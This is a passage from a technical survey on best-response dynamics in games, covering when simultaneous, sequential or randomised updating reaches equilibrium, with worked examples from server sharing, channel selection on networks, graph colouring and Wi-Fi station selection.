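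Simultaneous play can still fail with three players in some potential games. If three identical users share two identical servers and all start on A, they swing back and forth together, just as two users do. This happens from two of the eight possible starting positions, and with 100 users it happens from any uneven split. Random potential games have few players and many actions, while the server game has many players and two actions. The random games also give each combination of actions its own value, so no two players are in the same position. Many allocation problems are more like the server game, with similar users choosing among a few similar resources, and the simulations provide little evidence about those.

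Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also compare simultaneous best responses with *softmax policy gradient*, a standard learning method in which each player keeps a probability for every action and gradually shifts weight towards actions with higher payoffs. In three-player games with 50 actions and λ of at least 0.85, the gradient method often took several thousand steps, roughly a thousand times as many as best responses. With 100 actions, it took between a thousand and ten thousand times as many. The gradient method usually ended at equilibria with slightly higher payoffs, but its players earned much less before reaching them.

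The comparison counts steps, which favours best responses because a best responder must know the payoff of each of its 50 actions against the others' last choices to take one step. Policy gradient methods can work from sampled payoffs alone, so a user who learns a server's speed only by trying it could use one but could not calculate a best response.

### Taking turns without a potential

Sequential play is certain to stop if the game has a potential. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens without one, drawing every player's payoffs independently so that the players' interests are unrelated. About 63% of large games drawn this way have a pure equilibrium. Whether sequential best responses reach one depends heavily on the order in which players move.

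One of their examples has three players with two actions each, so the eight combinations of actions form the corners of a cube. The only pure equilibrium is (1, 2, 1), in which Players 1 and 3 choose action 1 and Player 2 chooses action 2. Play starts at (1, 1, 1), and the players move in the fixed order 1, 2, 3.

| Turn | Player to move | Actions after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | (2, 1, 1) |
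| 2 | Player 2 | (2, 2, 1) |
| 3 | Player 3 | (2, 2, 2) |
| 4 | Player 1 | (2, 2, 2), no change |
| 5 | Player 2 | (2, 1, 2) |
| 6 | Player 3 | (2, 1, 1) |
| 7 | Player 1 | (2, 1, 1), no change |

Turn 8 repeats turn 2, so play cycles through the same four corners forever. The equilibrium is one step from (2, 2, 1), but only Player 1 can take that step, and Player 3 always moves next when play arrives there. If the next player is drawn at random, Players 1 and 3 are equally likely to be the first to leave (2, 2, 1), so play reaches the equilibrium with probability one half each time it gets there. If Player 2 moves first from (1, 1, 1), that move reaches the equilibrium immediately.

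Heinrich and colleagues prove that a fixed rotation almost always gets stuck in large games. Let q be the number of combinations of actions that a player's opponents can choose, counted for the player who faces the fewest. With n players, where n is at least three, the probability that a fixed rotation reaches a pure equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{6n\sqrt{\log q}}{\sqrt{q}}.$$

For 30 players with two actions each, this is about 3.5%, and for 40 players about 0.2%. The probability also has a proven lower bound of 1/(4√(nq)), so it falls roughly as 1/√q.

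The square root arises for the same reason as the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. Under a fixed rotation, the current actions and the next player to move determine everything that follows. If a player faces the same combination of opposing actions on two of its turns, it makes the same choice both times, and play repeats from there. A repeated combination becomes likely after about √q of a player's turns. Finding an equilibrium by reaching new combinations would take on the order of q turns, so the rotation nearly always starts to loop first.

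Play in random order can leave such a loop because the player who can break it will eventually get a turn at the right moment. In simulations of 10,000 games of each size, random-order play with three or more players reached an equilibrium in about 63% of games, which was nearly every game that had one. The only proof Heinrich and colleagues could cite covers games with many players and two actions each, and they conjectured that the same holds for other games.

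They also simulated three-player games in which the players repeat a longer sequence of turns, with some players appearing more than once. Play reached an equilibrium more often with longer sequences, but successful runs took more turns on average. Heinrich and colleagues cite a result that in potential games, where every order succeeds, a fixed rotation is the fastest order on average. Rotating turns is therefore better when the game is known to have a potential, and drawing them at random is better otherwise.

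*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of the missing theory. It calls a game *connected* if it has a pure equilibrium and, from every combination of actions that is not a pure equilibrium, players can reach every pure equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time. Among games that have a pure equilibrium, the connected share approaches 98.7% with three players and 99.998% with four as the number of actions grows. It approaches 100% as the number of players grows, however many actions they have.

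In a connected game, random-order play reaches an equilibrium with probability one, because from any state there is some chance that the draws will follow a chain that leads to one. Randomised best response does too, because the coin tosses sometimes activate one player at a time in the right order. Damping therefore eventually reaches an equilibrium in almost all large games with three or more players and a pure equilibrium, even without a potential. But these results do not limit how long it takes, which can be enormous even in simple games, such as 10,000 users moving between two servers with p = 0.1.

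### When only the choice of action can break the loop

With two players and independent payoffs, drawing the next mover at random does not make the players more likely to reach an equilibrium than strict alternation. A player who gets two turns in a row has nothing to change on the second, so play passes through the same states and takes twice as long on average. Heinrich and colleagues show that the probability of reaching an equilibrium is about √(π/m) when each player has m actions. This is 25% for 50 actions and 8% for 500, although about 63% of games have an equilibrium. In the remaining runs, the players repeat a cycle of states. Karelas and colleagues find that the longest cycle in such a game typically grows in proportion to √m.

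Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2024), in *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, study two-player games in which the players' payoffs for each combination of actions are identical with some fixed probability and independent otherwise. If that probability is above zero, however small, alternating best responses reach an equilibrium with high probability once the players have enough actions.

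Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When “Better” is better than “Best”*, compare best responses with *better responses*, in which a player picks at random among all actions that would improve its payoff. They prove that when the players' payoffs are independent and each player has many actions, better responses reach an equilibrium in almost every two-player game that has one, while best responses almost always get trapped before reaching one. With 100 actions each, best responses reach an equilibrium with probability at most 19%.

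A best responder has only one reply to each opposing action, so when it faces an action for the second time, it repeats its earlier reply and play loops. A better responder may choose a different improvement the second time. A set of action combinations can trap better responders only if no improving move by either player leads out of it, so the set must contain the moving player's highest payoff in every row and column it touches. Amiet and colleagues show that a large random game with an equilibrium is very unlikely to contain such a set.

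### How much memory simultaneous players need

Better responses still require players to take turns. Players who move simultaneously can instead use more information about the past. Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) work out in *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* how many past rounds players must see to be sure of reaching a pure equilibrium from any starting point in every game that has one. The players all move at once, and each knows only its own payoffs and everyone's actions in the last few rounds. The table combines their results with earlier ones by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell.

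| Type of rule | Rounds each player sees | Games in which some rule always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | No size of game |
| Deterministic | 2 | All games in which every player has at least four actions |
| Deterministic | 3 | All games |
| Randomised | 1 | Two-player games in which one player has only two actions |
| Randomised | 2 | All games |

Simultaneous best response is a deterministic rule that looks back one round, so the first row means that no other rule of this kind could work in every game. The fourth row is less restrictive if every best response is unique. A randomised rule with one round of memory then succeeds in all two-player games and in three-player games where one player has only two actions, but not in any larger game.

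One-round rules are limited by what a player can learn from a single round. A player whose action is a best response must stay, because it cannot tell whether the others are also playing best responses, and moving might destroy an equilibrium. A player whose action is not a best response must sometimes move, or play could stop at a state that is not an equilibrium. One rule that meets both conditions, and works whenever any one-round rule does, has each player who is not playing a best response pick uniformly from all its actions, including the current one. In the two-server game, this is randomised best response with p = 0.5. The rule can fail in larger games because play can get trapped in a set of states where the players whose moves would lead out are always playing best responses, and so never move.

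Randomised best response also depends only on the previous round's actions, so it cannot succeed in every game. This limit is compatible with Johnston and colleagues' result that the method works in all but a small share of large games.

Deterministic players with three rounds of memory can search every combination of actions in an agreed order. They mark a combination as the candidate by playing it twice in a row. Each player then plays a best response to it, keeping its current action if that is already a best response. If nobody changes action, the candidate is an equilibrium and play stops there. If anyone does, all players see that the candidate is not an equilibrium and go to the next combination.

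Suppose two users share server A and their list runs AA, AB, BB, BA, where the first letter is User 1's server. They play AA twice, and then both best-respond, which gives BB. Because they repeated AA and then left it, they move on to AB. They play AB again to mark it as the new candidate, and since both are content, they stay. Here a best response signals that someone is unhappy. If the users treated it as a final move, they would cycle between AA and BB.

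The players don't need turns or coin tosses, but they must agree on the list, and its order determines how long the search takes. Suppose 100 users start on server A and the list is in binary counting order, with 0 for a user on A and 1 for a user on B. The first even split comes after about 10^15 entries. If the list is in random order, about one entry in 12 is an even split. If the list starts with an even split, the users can settle almost at once, but only because they agreed in advance who goes where, and simultaneous play was supposed to avoid that coordination.

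## Neighbours in a network who affect only each other

In the server games, any user can end up sharing a server with any other. In many other settings, players can affect only those near them. A radio transmitter, for example, interferes only with others in range. Game theorists model this with a *graph*, in which each player is a node and an edge joins any two players who affect each other, called *neighbours*.

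Suppose each device in a network picks one of two channels and loses one unit of payoff for every neighbour on the same channel. An edge is *conflicting* if the devices at its ends share a channel. A device with d neighbours, c of them on its own channel, has c conflicts now and would have d − c after switching, so it gains by switching only if more than half of its neighbours share its channel. Such a device is *unstable*. When one device switches alone, the total number of conflicting edges changes by exactly as much as that device's own conflicts, so this total is a potential function. Each move under a sequential schedule removes at least one conflict, so a network with m edges settles after at most m moves.

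Penna and Viennot analyse the matching version, in which players want to agree with their neighbours and an edge conflicts if its ends differ. On a *two-sided* graph, where the nodes form two groups and every edge runs between them, the matching and avoiding versions are the same game, because swapping the names of the two channels for one group turns one version into the other, as it does with two players. Payoffs and best responses carry over, and so does everything that follows from a given update schedule.

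No such relabelling exists for a triangle, because three players can all match but cannot all differ with only two channels. Penna and Viennot's proofs still cover both versions on any graph. They rely only on the fact that an edge changes between matched and mismatched when exactly one of its ends switches channel, and stays the same when both do. This holds whether the players want to match or to avoid each other. The discussion below uses the avoiding version.

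### When every device responds at once

Four devices in a ring, all on channel 1, behave like the users who share a server. Each conflicts with both its neighbours, so under a simultaneous schedule all four switch to channel 2, then back, forever. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) shows that simultaneous best responses in anti-coordination games on networks of any size reach either a Nash equilibrium or a two-cycle from any starting point, in a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of links in the network.

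One way to see why is to give every device two copies, one for its channel in even rounds and one for odd rounds, and to link each copy to the opposite copies of the device's neighbours. Simultaneous play on the network is then alternating play between the two groups of copies. Copies in the same group are never neighbours, so they can all move together without changing one another's best responses. The number of conflicts between the groups therefore keeps falling until nothing changes. Each device then has one fixed channel for even rounds and one for odd rounds. If the two are the same for every device, play is at an equilibrium, and otherwise it is in a two-cycle. Ties need extra care, because a tied device keeps its latest channel, which belongs to the other copy. In general, simultaneous play splits into two separate processes only when there are two players. Here it does so for any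 number of players because each payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each neighbour.

Which ending is more likely depends on whether the players want to match. When they do, simultaneous play can work very well. Goel and Sah (2026), in *Majority Dynamics on Sparse Random Graphs*, study random networks of N nodes in which every node adopts the majority opinion of its neighbours each day. If the average number of neighbours is at least N^ε for some fixed ε > 0, a random start almost always leads to unanimity within on the order of 1/ε days.

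The same result implies a coordination failure for devices that avoid each other. Each device's best response is the opposite of what most of its neighbours are doing. Apart from ties, the devices therefore make the same choices as matching players would, with the channel names swapped in every other round. When matching players would reach unanimity, the avoiding devices all end up on one channel and switch together in every round, so every edge stays in conflict.

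### Moving with a small probability

Penna and Viennot's remedy is randomised best response, in which each device updates with a small probability p in each round. They work out how small p must be for the number of conflicts to fall on average. If no two neighbours moved in the same round, each move by an unstable device would remove at least one more conflict than it created. With U unstable devices, the number of conflicts would then fall by at least pU per round on average.

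This estimate needs correcting for edges whose ends are both unstable. Such an edge changes status only if exactly one end moves, which has probability 2p(1−p) = 2p − 2p². Adding up the two devices' separate moves gives 2p, which is too much by 2p². For an edge without a conflict, the error exaggerates the harm and can be ignored. For a conflicting edge, it exaggerates the benefit. Let D be the largest number of neighbours that any device has. The U unstable devices have at most D conflicting edges each, and an edge between two of them is counted twice, so there are at most DU/2 edges to correct. The total correction is at most 2p² · DU/2 = p²DU, and so

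$$\text{expected change in conflicts} \le -pU + p^2DU = -pU(1-pD).$$

This is negative whenever p is below 1/D. If a device has 20 neighbours and each moves with a probability below 1/20, fewer than one of them moves per round on average, so the device's information about its neighbours is mostly still correct when it acts.

While any device is unstable, the number of conflicts falls by at least p(1−pD) per round on average, so a network that starts with m₀ conflicts takes at most m₀/(p(1−pD)) rounds on average to reach an equilibrium. This bound is lowest at p = 1/(2D), where it equals 4Dm₀.

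In the ring of four, D is 2 and all four edges start in conflict. At p = 1/4, each edge loses its conflict with probability 2 · ¼ · ¾ = 0.375, so the expected number of conflicts falls by 1.5 in the first round. Adding up the devices' expected reductions as if each moved alone would give 4 · ¼ · 2 = 2, and the correction of 2p² for each of the four edges subtracts 0.5.

If one or three devices move in the first round, three devices end up on one channel and one on the other. Only the middle device of the three is then unstable, and once it moves, no conflicts remain. If two opposite devices move, no conflicts remain after that round. The expected time to reach an equilibrium is 4.2 rounds at p = 1/4, far below the bound of 32, and 2.3 rounds at p = 1/2. The proof does not cover p = 1/2, because it requires p < 1/D and 1/D is 1/2 here.

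Two adjacent devices may also move together. The ring then consists of two adjacent pairs, one on each channel, and every device has one neighbour on its own channel and one on the other. No device gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, though it has two conflicts and the best equilibrium has none. Play ends in this equilibrium 21% of the time at p = 1/4 and 29% at p = 1/2. If the four devices take turns from the same start, they always remove every conflict, because after the first move only the device opposite the mover would gain by switching.

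### What each device needs to know

To set p = 1/(2D), a device needs to know the largest number of neighbours anywhere in the network, or at least an upper limit on it. Penna and Viennot also analyse rules that use more or less information. With convenient values for their constants, their proofs give these bounds:

| What a device knows | Probability of switching when unstable | Expected rounds, at most |
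|---|---|---|
| The largest number of neighbours in the network, D | 1/(2D) | 4Dm₀ |
| Its own number of neighbours, d | 1/(4d) | 8Dm₀ |
| How many unstable neighbours share its channel, k | 1/(4(k+1)) | 8m₀ |

The rule based on a device's own number of neighbours has a slightly worse guarantee than the uniform rule but can be much faster. Suppose a hub is linked to 100 outer devices, which have no other neighbours, and all of them start on the same channel. Under the uniform rule, each device moves with probability 1/200, and the last outer device takes about 1,000 rounds to leave the hub's channel. Under the own-number rule, the hub moves with probability 1/400 and the others with probability 1/4, so play usually ends in about 18 rounds. The device with the most neighbours should move least often, because its move affects the most others.

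In the last row, unstable devices announce that they are unstable before any of them switches. A device with k unstable neighbours on its channel then switches with probability inversely proportional to k + 1. The bound no longer contains D, because a device can have k such neighbours only if the network has at least k + 1 unstable devices. Switching probabilities are therefore low only when many devices are unstable, and conflicts fall by at least 1/8 per round on average.

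Penna and Viennot give a network in which this makes a real difference. A tightly linked group of nodes is followed by a series of paths, and change spreads through the paths node by node, with at most two nodes unstable at a time. Each of the n nodes has about √n neighbours. Under the uniform rule, a node whose turn has come still waits about √n rounds, even though no nearby node is competing with it, so the whole process takes on the order of n^1.5 rounds. With announcements, it takes on the order of n rounds.

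The approach also extends to networks where each edge has its own potential game, so neighbours can affect each other to different degrees and devices can have more than two actions. A neighbour that interferes ten times as strongly then counts as ten neighbours when D is calculated. With this D, the bound for n devices grows as nD² if every device's probability is c/D, where c is a constant between 0 and 1/2.

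### How long a fixed probability can keep a network cycling

If p does not depend on the network, play can take exponentially long. Penna and Viennot prove this for *complete two-sided graphs*, which have two groups of n devices. Each device is linked to every device in the other group and to none in its own, so it has D = n neighbours.

Suppose most devices in both groups are on channel 1. Everyone on channel 1 is then unstable and moves with probability p, so each group behaves like the large crowd in the two-server game. The groups end up switching back and forth together, with about 1/(2−p) of each on the fuller channel. This stops only if chance leaves one group evenly split or the two groups with majorities on different channels. The groups then move to separate channels, and every conflict disappears. Penna and Viennot show that the expected wait for this grows exponentially with n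 for any fixed p, however small.

The effect is much larger in bigger networks, such as one with two groups of 1,000 devices and two thirds of each group on channel 1. At p = 0.5, the swing continues for about 4 × 10²⁶ rounds on average. At p = 0.1, it ends by chance within a few dozen rounds, and the network settles after roughly 100. At p = 1/2,000, which is 1/(2D), the network is guaranteed to settle in reasonable time, but it takes about 15,500 rounds because very few devices move in each round. The guaranteed rule is therefore about 150 times slower here than p = 0.1, even though 0.1 is a hundred times larger than 1/D.

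Play settles in polynomial time for p below 1/D, but it can take exponentially long if p is 1/D^c for a constant c below 1/3. These results don't cover the values of p in between, which with a million neighbours run from one in a million to about 1/100. Penna and Viennot ask whether 1/D is essentially the true threshold, which would mean that for every c below 1 there are networks where play doesn't settle in polynomial time at p = 1/D^c. No later paper appears to have answered this.

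A sharper calculation on the same graphs lowers the upper end of the gap. While the swing lasts, the devices behave independently, and in the long run each is on the emptier channel with probability (1−p)/(2−p). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent events, then gives a probability of at most exp(−np²/8) that a particular group reaches an even split in a particular round. The wait is therefore exponential for every c below 1/2. At p = 1/√D, however, random fluctuations are about as large as the imbalance, so the swing soon ends. A proof that p between 1/D and 1/√D can also fail would need a different kind of network.

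### Colouring graphs and scheduling sensors

Engineers tried fixed activation probabilities on networks well before these proofs. Their problem was *graph colouring*, in which each node picks one of k colours and tries to differ from its neighbours. Kestrel Institute's *Soft Graph Coloring* uses this problem to model the scheduling of sensors that communicate by radio. The nodes are the sensors, the colours are time slots in a repeating schedule, and an edge joins two sensors that should not be active at the same time.

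*An Experimental Assessment of a Stochastic, Anytime, Decentralized, Soft Colourer* (Fitzpatrick and Meertens, 2001) tests a method in which every node activates with the same probability p in each step and chooses the colour least used among its neighbours in the previous step. The runs lasted up to 10,000 steps on grids of 1,000 to 5,000 nodes. Each node had about eight neighbours, and four colours were just enough to avoid all conflicts. Conflicts were measured on a scale where a random colouring scores 1.

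The best values of p were about 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.1, conflicts fell smoothly but more slowly. At 0.85, the colouring stayed poor for roughly the first 100 steps but eventually became as good as with lower values. At 0.9, it was worse than random, and the nodes kept changing colour without making progress, which Fitzpatrick and Meertens call "thrashing".

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2005), in *Distributed stochastic search and distributed breakout*, found the same kind of threshold in the *distributed stochastic algorithm*, a closely related method that they tested on graph colouring and sensor scheduling. Its solutions suddenly became much worse once the degree of parallel activity passed a critical value. They also compared it with the distributed breakout algorithm, which adjusts edge weights to escape from poor solutions. Breakout always colours a graph without loops, in O(n²) steps for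 n nodes, but it may never stop on a graph with loops. When its parallelism was controlled, the stochastic algorithm found solutions that were as good or better and sent far fewer messages, so Zhang and colleagues recommended it for their scheduling problems.

The thresholds in these experiments are much higher than 1/D. With more than two colours, Penna and Viennot's guarantee covers p below 1/(2D), which is 1/16 for the grids, yet p = 0.85 worked. One reason is that the guarantee must hold for every network and every starting point, including those where all of a node's neighbours would switch to the same colour. Another is that the nodes in the experiments started with random colours, so neighbours often had different colours to switch to.

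Fitzpatrick and Meertens (2002), in *Experiments on Dense Graphs with a Stochastic, Peer-to-Peer Colorer*, tested this on random graphs with far more neighbours per node. They used 900 nodes and ten colours, and built each graph so that a conflict-free colouring existed. With 200 neighbours per node, they expected to need p of around 1/200, but values between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best, even though about 40 of a node's neighbours activated in each step. The nodes soon found a conflict-free colouring. With 800 neighbours, the colouring at p = 0.2 was at first worse than random, but it too became conflict-free.

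Fitzpatrick and Meertens suggest that what matters is whether the two ends of an edge activate together, which depends on p and not on the number of neighbours. This cannot be true of all networks. On a complete two-sided graph with 10,000 devices in each group and two channels, p = 0.2 produces a swing that lasts more than 10²⁰ rounds. There, every device in a group has the same neighbours and only one other channel to move to. In a random graph with ten colours, nodes have different neighbours and several alternatives, so nodes that move simultaneously are less likely to choose the same colour.

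Some overshooting can help. In graphs with 100 neighbours per node, p = 0.6 gave the fewest total conflicts over 10,000 steps, although the quality of the colouring varied greatly from step to step. Lower probabilities left the nodes stuck in colourings that no single node could improve. The ring of four has an equilibrium of this kind, with two conflicts. A lower probability may still be preferable for a sensor network that needs a usable schedule at every moment, because the results are steadier.

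Nodes can also cause conflicts by making moves that leave them no better off. With many more colours than necessary, a node in the 2001 experiments often had several conflict-free colours and chose among them at random every time it activated, even if its current colour had no conflict. Two neighbours sometimes chose the same one, so conflicts kept reappearing and settled near p/(2−p), or 0.18 at p = 0.3, on the scale where random is 1. Fitzpatrick and Meertens solved this by letting a node activate only if it had a conflict. On the grids, this removed every conflict in about 140 steps with seven colours and 40 with eight.

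Nodes can instead update in turns. Updating one at a time is slow in a network of thousands, and unnecessary, since nodes that are not neighbours can safely move together. A schedule that keeps only neighbours apart is itself a colouring of the graph, but it is easier to find than Fitzpatrick and Meertens suggest when they object that it is probably as hard to find as the solution. The schedule may use more time slots than the original problem has colours, and D + 1 slots are always enough. In a two-sided graph, two slots are enough. If two thirds of each group in the complete two-sided graph are on channel 1, the first group to move all ends up on channel 2 and the other group then all ends up on channel 1, which removes every conflict in two rounds. But someone has to assign the slots, and reassign them when nodes fail or join. The Kestrel researchers removed and reinserted nodes during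 their runs and found that the random method recovered from occasional large changes and kept improving.

### Dividing time among neighbours

A network game with no apparent potential function can still settle under a sequential schedule. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (Lee, Livanos and colleagues, 2018) models people who divide limited time among their acquaintances. Each person proposes a meeting length to each neighbour, and the two meet for the shorter of the two times proposed. People get more out of longer meetings, but each extra minute is worth less than the one before, and two people may value the same meeting differently.

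Lee and colleagues prove that if people revise their proposals one at a time, in any order that gives everybody turns, play reaches a Nash equilibrium. To prove this, they track the total unused time in the network. A person who responds optimally either uses more of their time, which reduces the unused time of the neighbours they meet for longer, or moves time from one neighbour to another, which leaves the total unchanged. The total therefore never rises, and if people divide their time in whole units, such as seconds, it can fall only a finite number of times. Lee and colleagues then show that people cannot keep moving time between neighbours forever while the total stays the same.

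Simultaneous revision can fail, as an example with five people who all know each other shows. They sit in a circle, each with 60 minutes, and each proposes 18 minutes to the next two people and 12 minutes to the other two. Every pair then has one offer of 18 minutes and one of 12, so all meetings last 12 minutes and everyone has 12 minutes left over. Each person's best response is to match the offers they received, which add up to exactly 60 minutes. If only one person did this, they would fill their hour. When all five do it, every 18 becomes a 12 and every 12 becomes an 18. All meetings still last 12 minutes, and in the next round the proposals change back.

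Taking turns guarantees an equilibrium, but not a good one. If everybody proposes zero minutes to everybody else, nobody meets, and nobody can gain by proposing more alone, because the shorter proposal counts. This is an equilibrium, and so is the best possible allocation. A person with time to spare can offer it to neighbours without losing anything, even if they have not yet offered any in return. Lee and colleagues call players who do this *optimistic*. Changing the order of turns cannot lead people away from an equilibrium where nobody meets, but optimism can, because the offers give neighbours a reason to respond.

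### Networks that cycle even when players take turns

Sequential best responses do not always converge on networks. In *graphical resource allocation games*, each player picks resources, and the value of a resource to a player depends on whether the player's neighbours also use it. If players value the resources differently, there may be no potential function, and best responses in a fixed order can cycle, as they can in Milchtaich's congestion games.

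Three devices that all interfere with one another are enough. The table gives each device's payoff on three channels, first if it has the channel to itself and then if it shares with one other device.

| | Channel X | Channel Y | Channel Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 5 alone, 1 shared | 4 alone, 2 shared | 0 |
| Device 2 | 4 alone, 2 shared | 0 | 5 alone, 1 shared |
| Device 3 | 0 | 5 alone, 1 shared | 4 alone, 2 shared |

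Each device has a preferred channel that degrades badly when shared and a second choice that degrades less. Suppose Devices 1 and 2 start on X and Device 3 on Y, and the devices take turns in the order 1, 2, 3.

| Turn | Device to move | Move | Its payoff | Channels of Devices 1, 2 and 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device 1 | X to Y | 1 to 2 | Y, X, Y |
| 2 | Device 2 | X to Z | 4 to 5 | Y, Z, Y |
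| 3 | Device 3 | Y to Z | 1 to 2 | Y, Z, Z |
| 4 | Device 1 | Y to X | 4 to 5 | X, Z, Z |
| 5 | Device 2 | Z to X | 1 to 2 | X, X, Z |
| 6 | Device 3 | Z to Y | 4 to 5 | X, X, Y |

After six turns the devices are back where they started, and every move was a best response that raised the mover's payoff. In one equilibrium, each device gets its favourite channel and a payoff of 5. That equilibrium is one move from the starting point, since Device 2 would switch to Z if it moved first.

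In every state of this loop, exactly two devices want to move. A move by the first continues the loop, and a move by the second leads to an equilibrium. If the next mover is drawn at random, the devices settle after two moves on average. Randomised best response also ends the loop for any p strictly between zero and one, because in each round there is some chance that only the second device moves.

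## Devices choosing Wi-Fi channels and mobile networks

A phone indoors is often in range of several Wi-Fi access points and mobile-phone masts. Its data speed depends on which station it uses and which other devices are using the same one. Signal strength differs from place to place, so two phones can rank the same stations differently, like the three devices in the loop above. Engineers have designed rules that let phones choose stations for themselves, and several of these make a phone switch only with some probability below one.

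### A switching rule with back-off

Aryafar, Keshavarz-Haddad and colleagues (2013), in *RAT Selection Games in HetNets*, proposed a rule of this kind. "RAT" stands for radio access technology, such as Wi-Fi or 3G, and a "HetNet" is a network that mixes several of them. Time runs in slots, and each phone overhears enough traffic at the other stations to estimate the speed it would get there. In every slot, each user's phone applies these steps to each of the other stations in range:

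1. Divide the speed expected at the new station by the current speed. Continue only if this ratio has been above a threshold η in each of the last T slots.
2. If the new station divides its capacity among users in a different way from the current one, continue only if the expected speed is also above a stored value h.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and switch if it is below $p^{m+1}$. Here p is a fixed probability below one, and m counts how many times in a row the user has switched in the same slot as somebody else joining the same station.
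4. After a switch, add one to m if another user joined the station in the same slot. Otherwise, set m back to zero.

The stored value h deals with a loop that can arise even when users move one at a time. The wait of T slots filters out brief changes in speed, but it does not stop users from switching together, because users who see the same station improve all start counting in the same slot. Only the random draw in step 3 staggers their moves.

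Aryafar and colleagues took the shrinking probability from Wi-Fi. Wi-Fi devices that share a channel wait a random number of short slots before sending, and they double the range of possible waits each time their data collides. Setting p = 1/2 in the switching rule has the same effect on a slower timescale. A user switches with probability 1/2 at first, 1/4 after one joint move and 1/8 after two.

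Shrinking the probability slightly slows down two users who share one of two identical stations. Leaving aside the T-slot wait, they separate after 2.3 rounds on average, compared with 2 rounds if the probability stays at 1/2, the best value for two users. A large crowd should benefit, because fewer and fewer users move at once. A user whose probability has fallen to 1/64 waits about 64 rounds for its next move, so after t rounds the probabilities are roughly of order 1/t. The users don't need to know how many of them there are, whereas the guarantees for networks assume that p is set from the number of neighbours.

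The threshold η also damps the swings. When a large crowd swings between two identical servers under a fixed p, the fuller server has 1/(1−p) times as many users as the other. If speed is inversely proportional to the number of users, a user who switches can expect a speed 1/(1−p) times higher. If η is at least that large, nobody moves and the swing ends. At p = 1/2, this requires a threshold of 2, but 100 users may then stop at any split up to 67–33, where those on the fuller server get about half the speed of the others. With η = 1.1, they stop only at 52–48 or closer.

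### Two ways of sharing a station

Step 2 of the rule exists because stations do not all share their capacity in the same way. A typical Wi-Fi access point is *throughput-fair*: it gives every user the same speed, whatever their signal. If $R_j$ is the speed user j would get alone, everyone gets

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/R_j}.$$

Many mobile networks are closer to *time-fair*. They give each of n users the same amount of time, so user i gets $R_i/n$. If one user could reach 54 megabits per second alone and another only 6, both would get 5.4 on a throughput-fair station, whereas they would get 27 and 3 on a time-fair one.

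If all stations are of one type, users who move one at a time, and only to raise their own speed, always reach an equilibrium. Aryafar and colleagues prove this for the throughput-fair case, where all users of a station get the same speed, by listing every user's speed from lowest to highest. When a user moves, the users of its old station speed up. The users of its new station slow down, but they still get more than the mover had before, because the mover now shares their speed and only moves to gain. The first entry that changes in the list therefore always rises, so no earlier list can return.

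In the time-fair case, the logarithm of a user's speed is $\log R_i - \log n$. The second term is the same for everybody at the station, so Rosenthal's construction gives a potential. *HetNets Selection by Clients* (Keshavarz-Haddad, Aryafar and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the same work, uses this potential to limit the number of moves. Each move raises the potential by at least log η, so a higher threshold η allows fewer moves. For 50 users whose possible speeds differ by a factor of up to nine, the formula allows at most about 2,700 moves at η = 1.1 and about 370 at η = 2. The paper's limit for throughput-fair stations grows exponentially with the number of users.

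All these proofs assume that one user moves at a time. Both papers leave out simultaneous moves, arguing that the random draw makes them rare and that p shrinks when they occur. The evidence that the randomised rule itself settles therefore comes from simulations.

### Simulated phones in a university building

Aryafar and colleagues measured signal strength at 100 locations on three floors of a large university building and converted the readings into data speeds. The average location had four mobile towers and five Wi-Fi access points in range. They then placed 10, 20 or 50 simulated users at random locations, gave each a choice of two or five stations, and ran the rule with p = 1/2 and T = 4 from 300 starting points.

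Play settled in every reported setting. Users switched fewer than 20 times each on average, and the slowest runs took less than about 200 slots. Adding users barely changed either figure, while adding stations slightly increased the number of switches. Raising η from 1 to 2 reduced switching by about one switch per user. Fifty users spread over several stations are a mild test, however, because the swings in the two-server game become hard to escape only with more users.

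A higher threshold η saves time because it creates more equilibria. In a smaller test, nine users each chose among two Wi-Fi stations and a 3G station, which gives 19,683 possible combinations. With η = 1, an average of eight of these were equilibria, and the number rose rapidly with η. The quality of the equilibria fell only slightly as long as η stayed below 2.

The users' speed estimates may also be wrong. When Aryafar and colleagues added random errors to them, users switched more often and some never stopped, because an error can make a worse station look better. Raising η in line with the size of the errors fixes this. In the 2017 simulations, when groups of two to five users joined or left a running network of about ten, it settled again within a few slots each time.

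Throughput-fair stations can also cause coordination failure in the second sense, a stable but poor equilibrium. Suppose User 1 could get a speed of 1 at station A and 54 at station B, and User 2 the reverse. If each is at its slow station, both get 1. If one joined the other, both would get 54/55, because the slower user limits both. Both would be 54 times faster if they swapped stations, but neither gains by moving alone, so no activation probability helps, as in the stag hunt. With time-fair stations, such a swap can at most double the users' speeds.

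### A loop with two users, and hysteresis

If some stations are throughput-fair and others time-fair, users can cycle even when they take turns. In an example by Aryafar and colleagues, stations a and c are time-fair, and b and d are throughput-fair. User 1 can get 7.2 megabits per second alone at a, 9 at b and 10.1 at c. User 2 can get 48 at b, 23.4 at c and 9 at d. User 1 starts at a and User 2 at b.

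| Move | Who moves | From and to | Mover's speed | Users 1 and 2 are then at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User 1 | a to b | 7.2 to 7.6 | b, b |
| 2 | User 2 | b to d | 7.6 to 9 | b, d |
| 3 | User 1 | b to c | 9 to 10.1 | c, d |
| 4 | User 2 | d to c | 9 to 11.7 | c, c |
| 5 | User 1 | c to a | 5.05 to 7.2 | a, c |
| 6 | User 2 | c to b | 23.4 to 48 | a, b |

Every move raises the mover's speed, and the sixth restores the starting position. But several of the moves are not best responses. At the start, User 1's best response is to move to c, where it would get 10.1, and this immediately produces an equilibrium. The loop requires users to take the first improvement they find, which the published rule allows because it tests stations one at a time from a list. If User 1's list runs a, b, c and User 2's runs d, c, b, and the users alternate, they follow the table.

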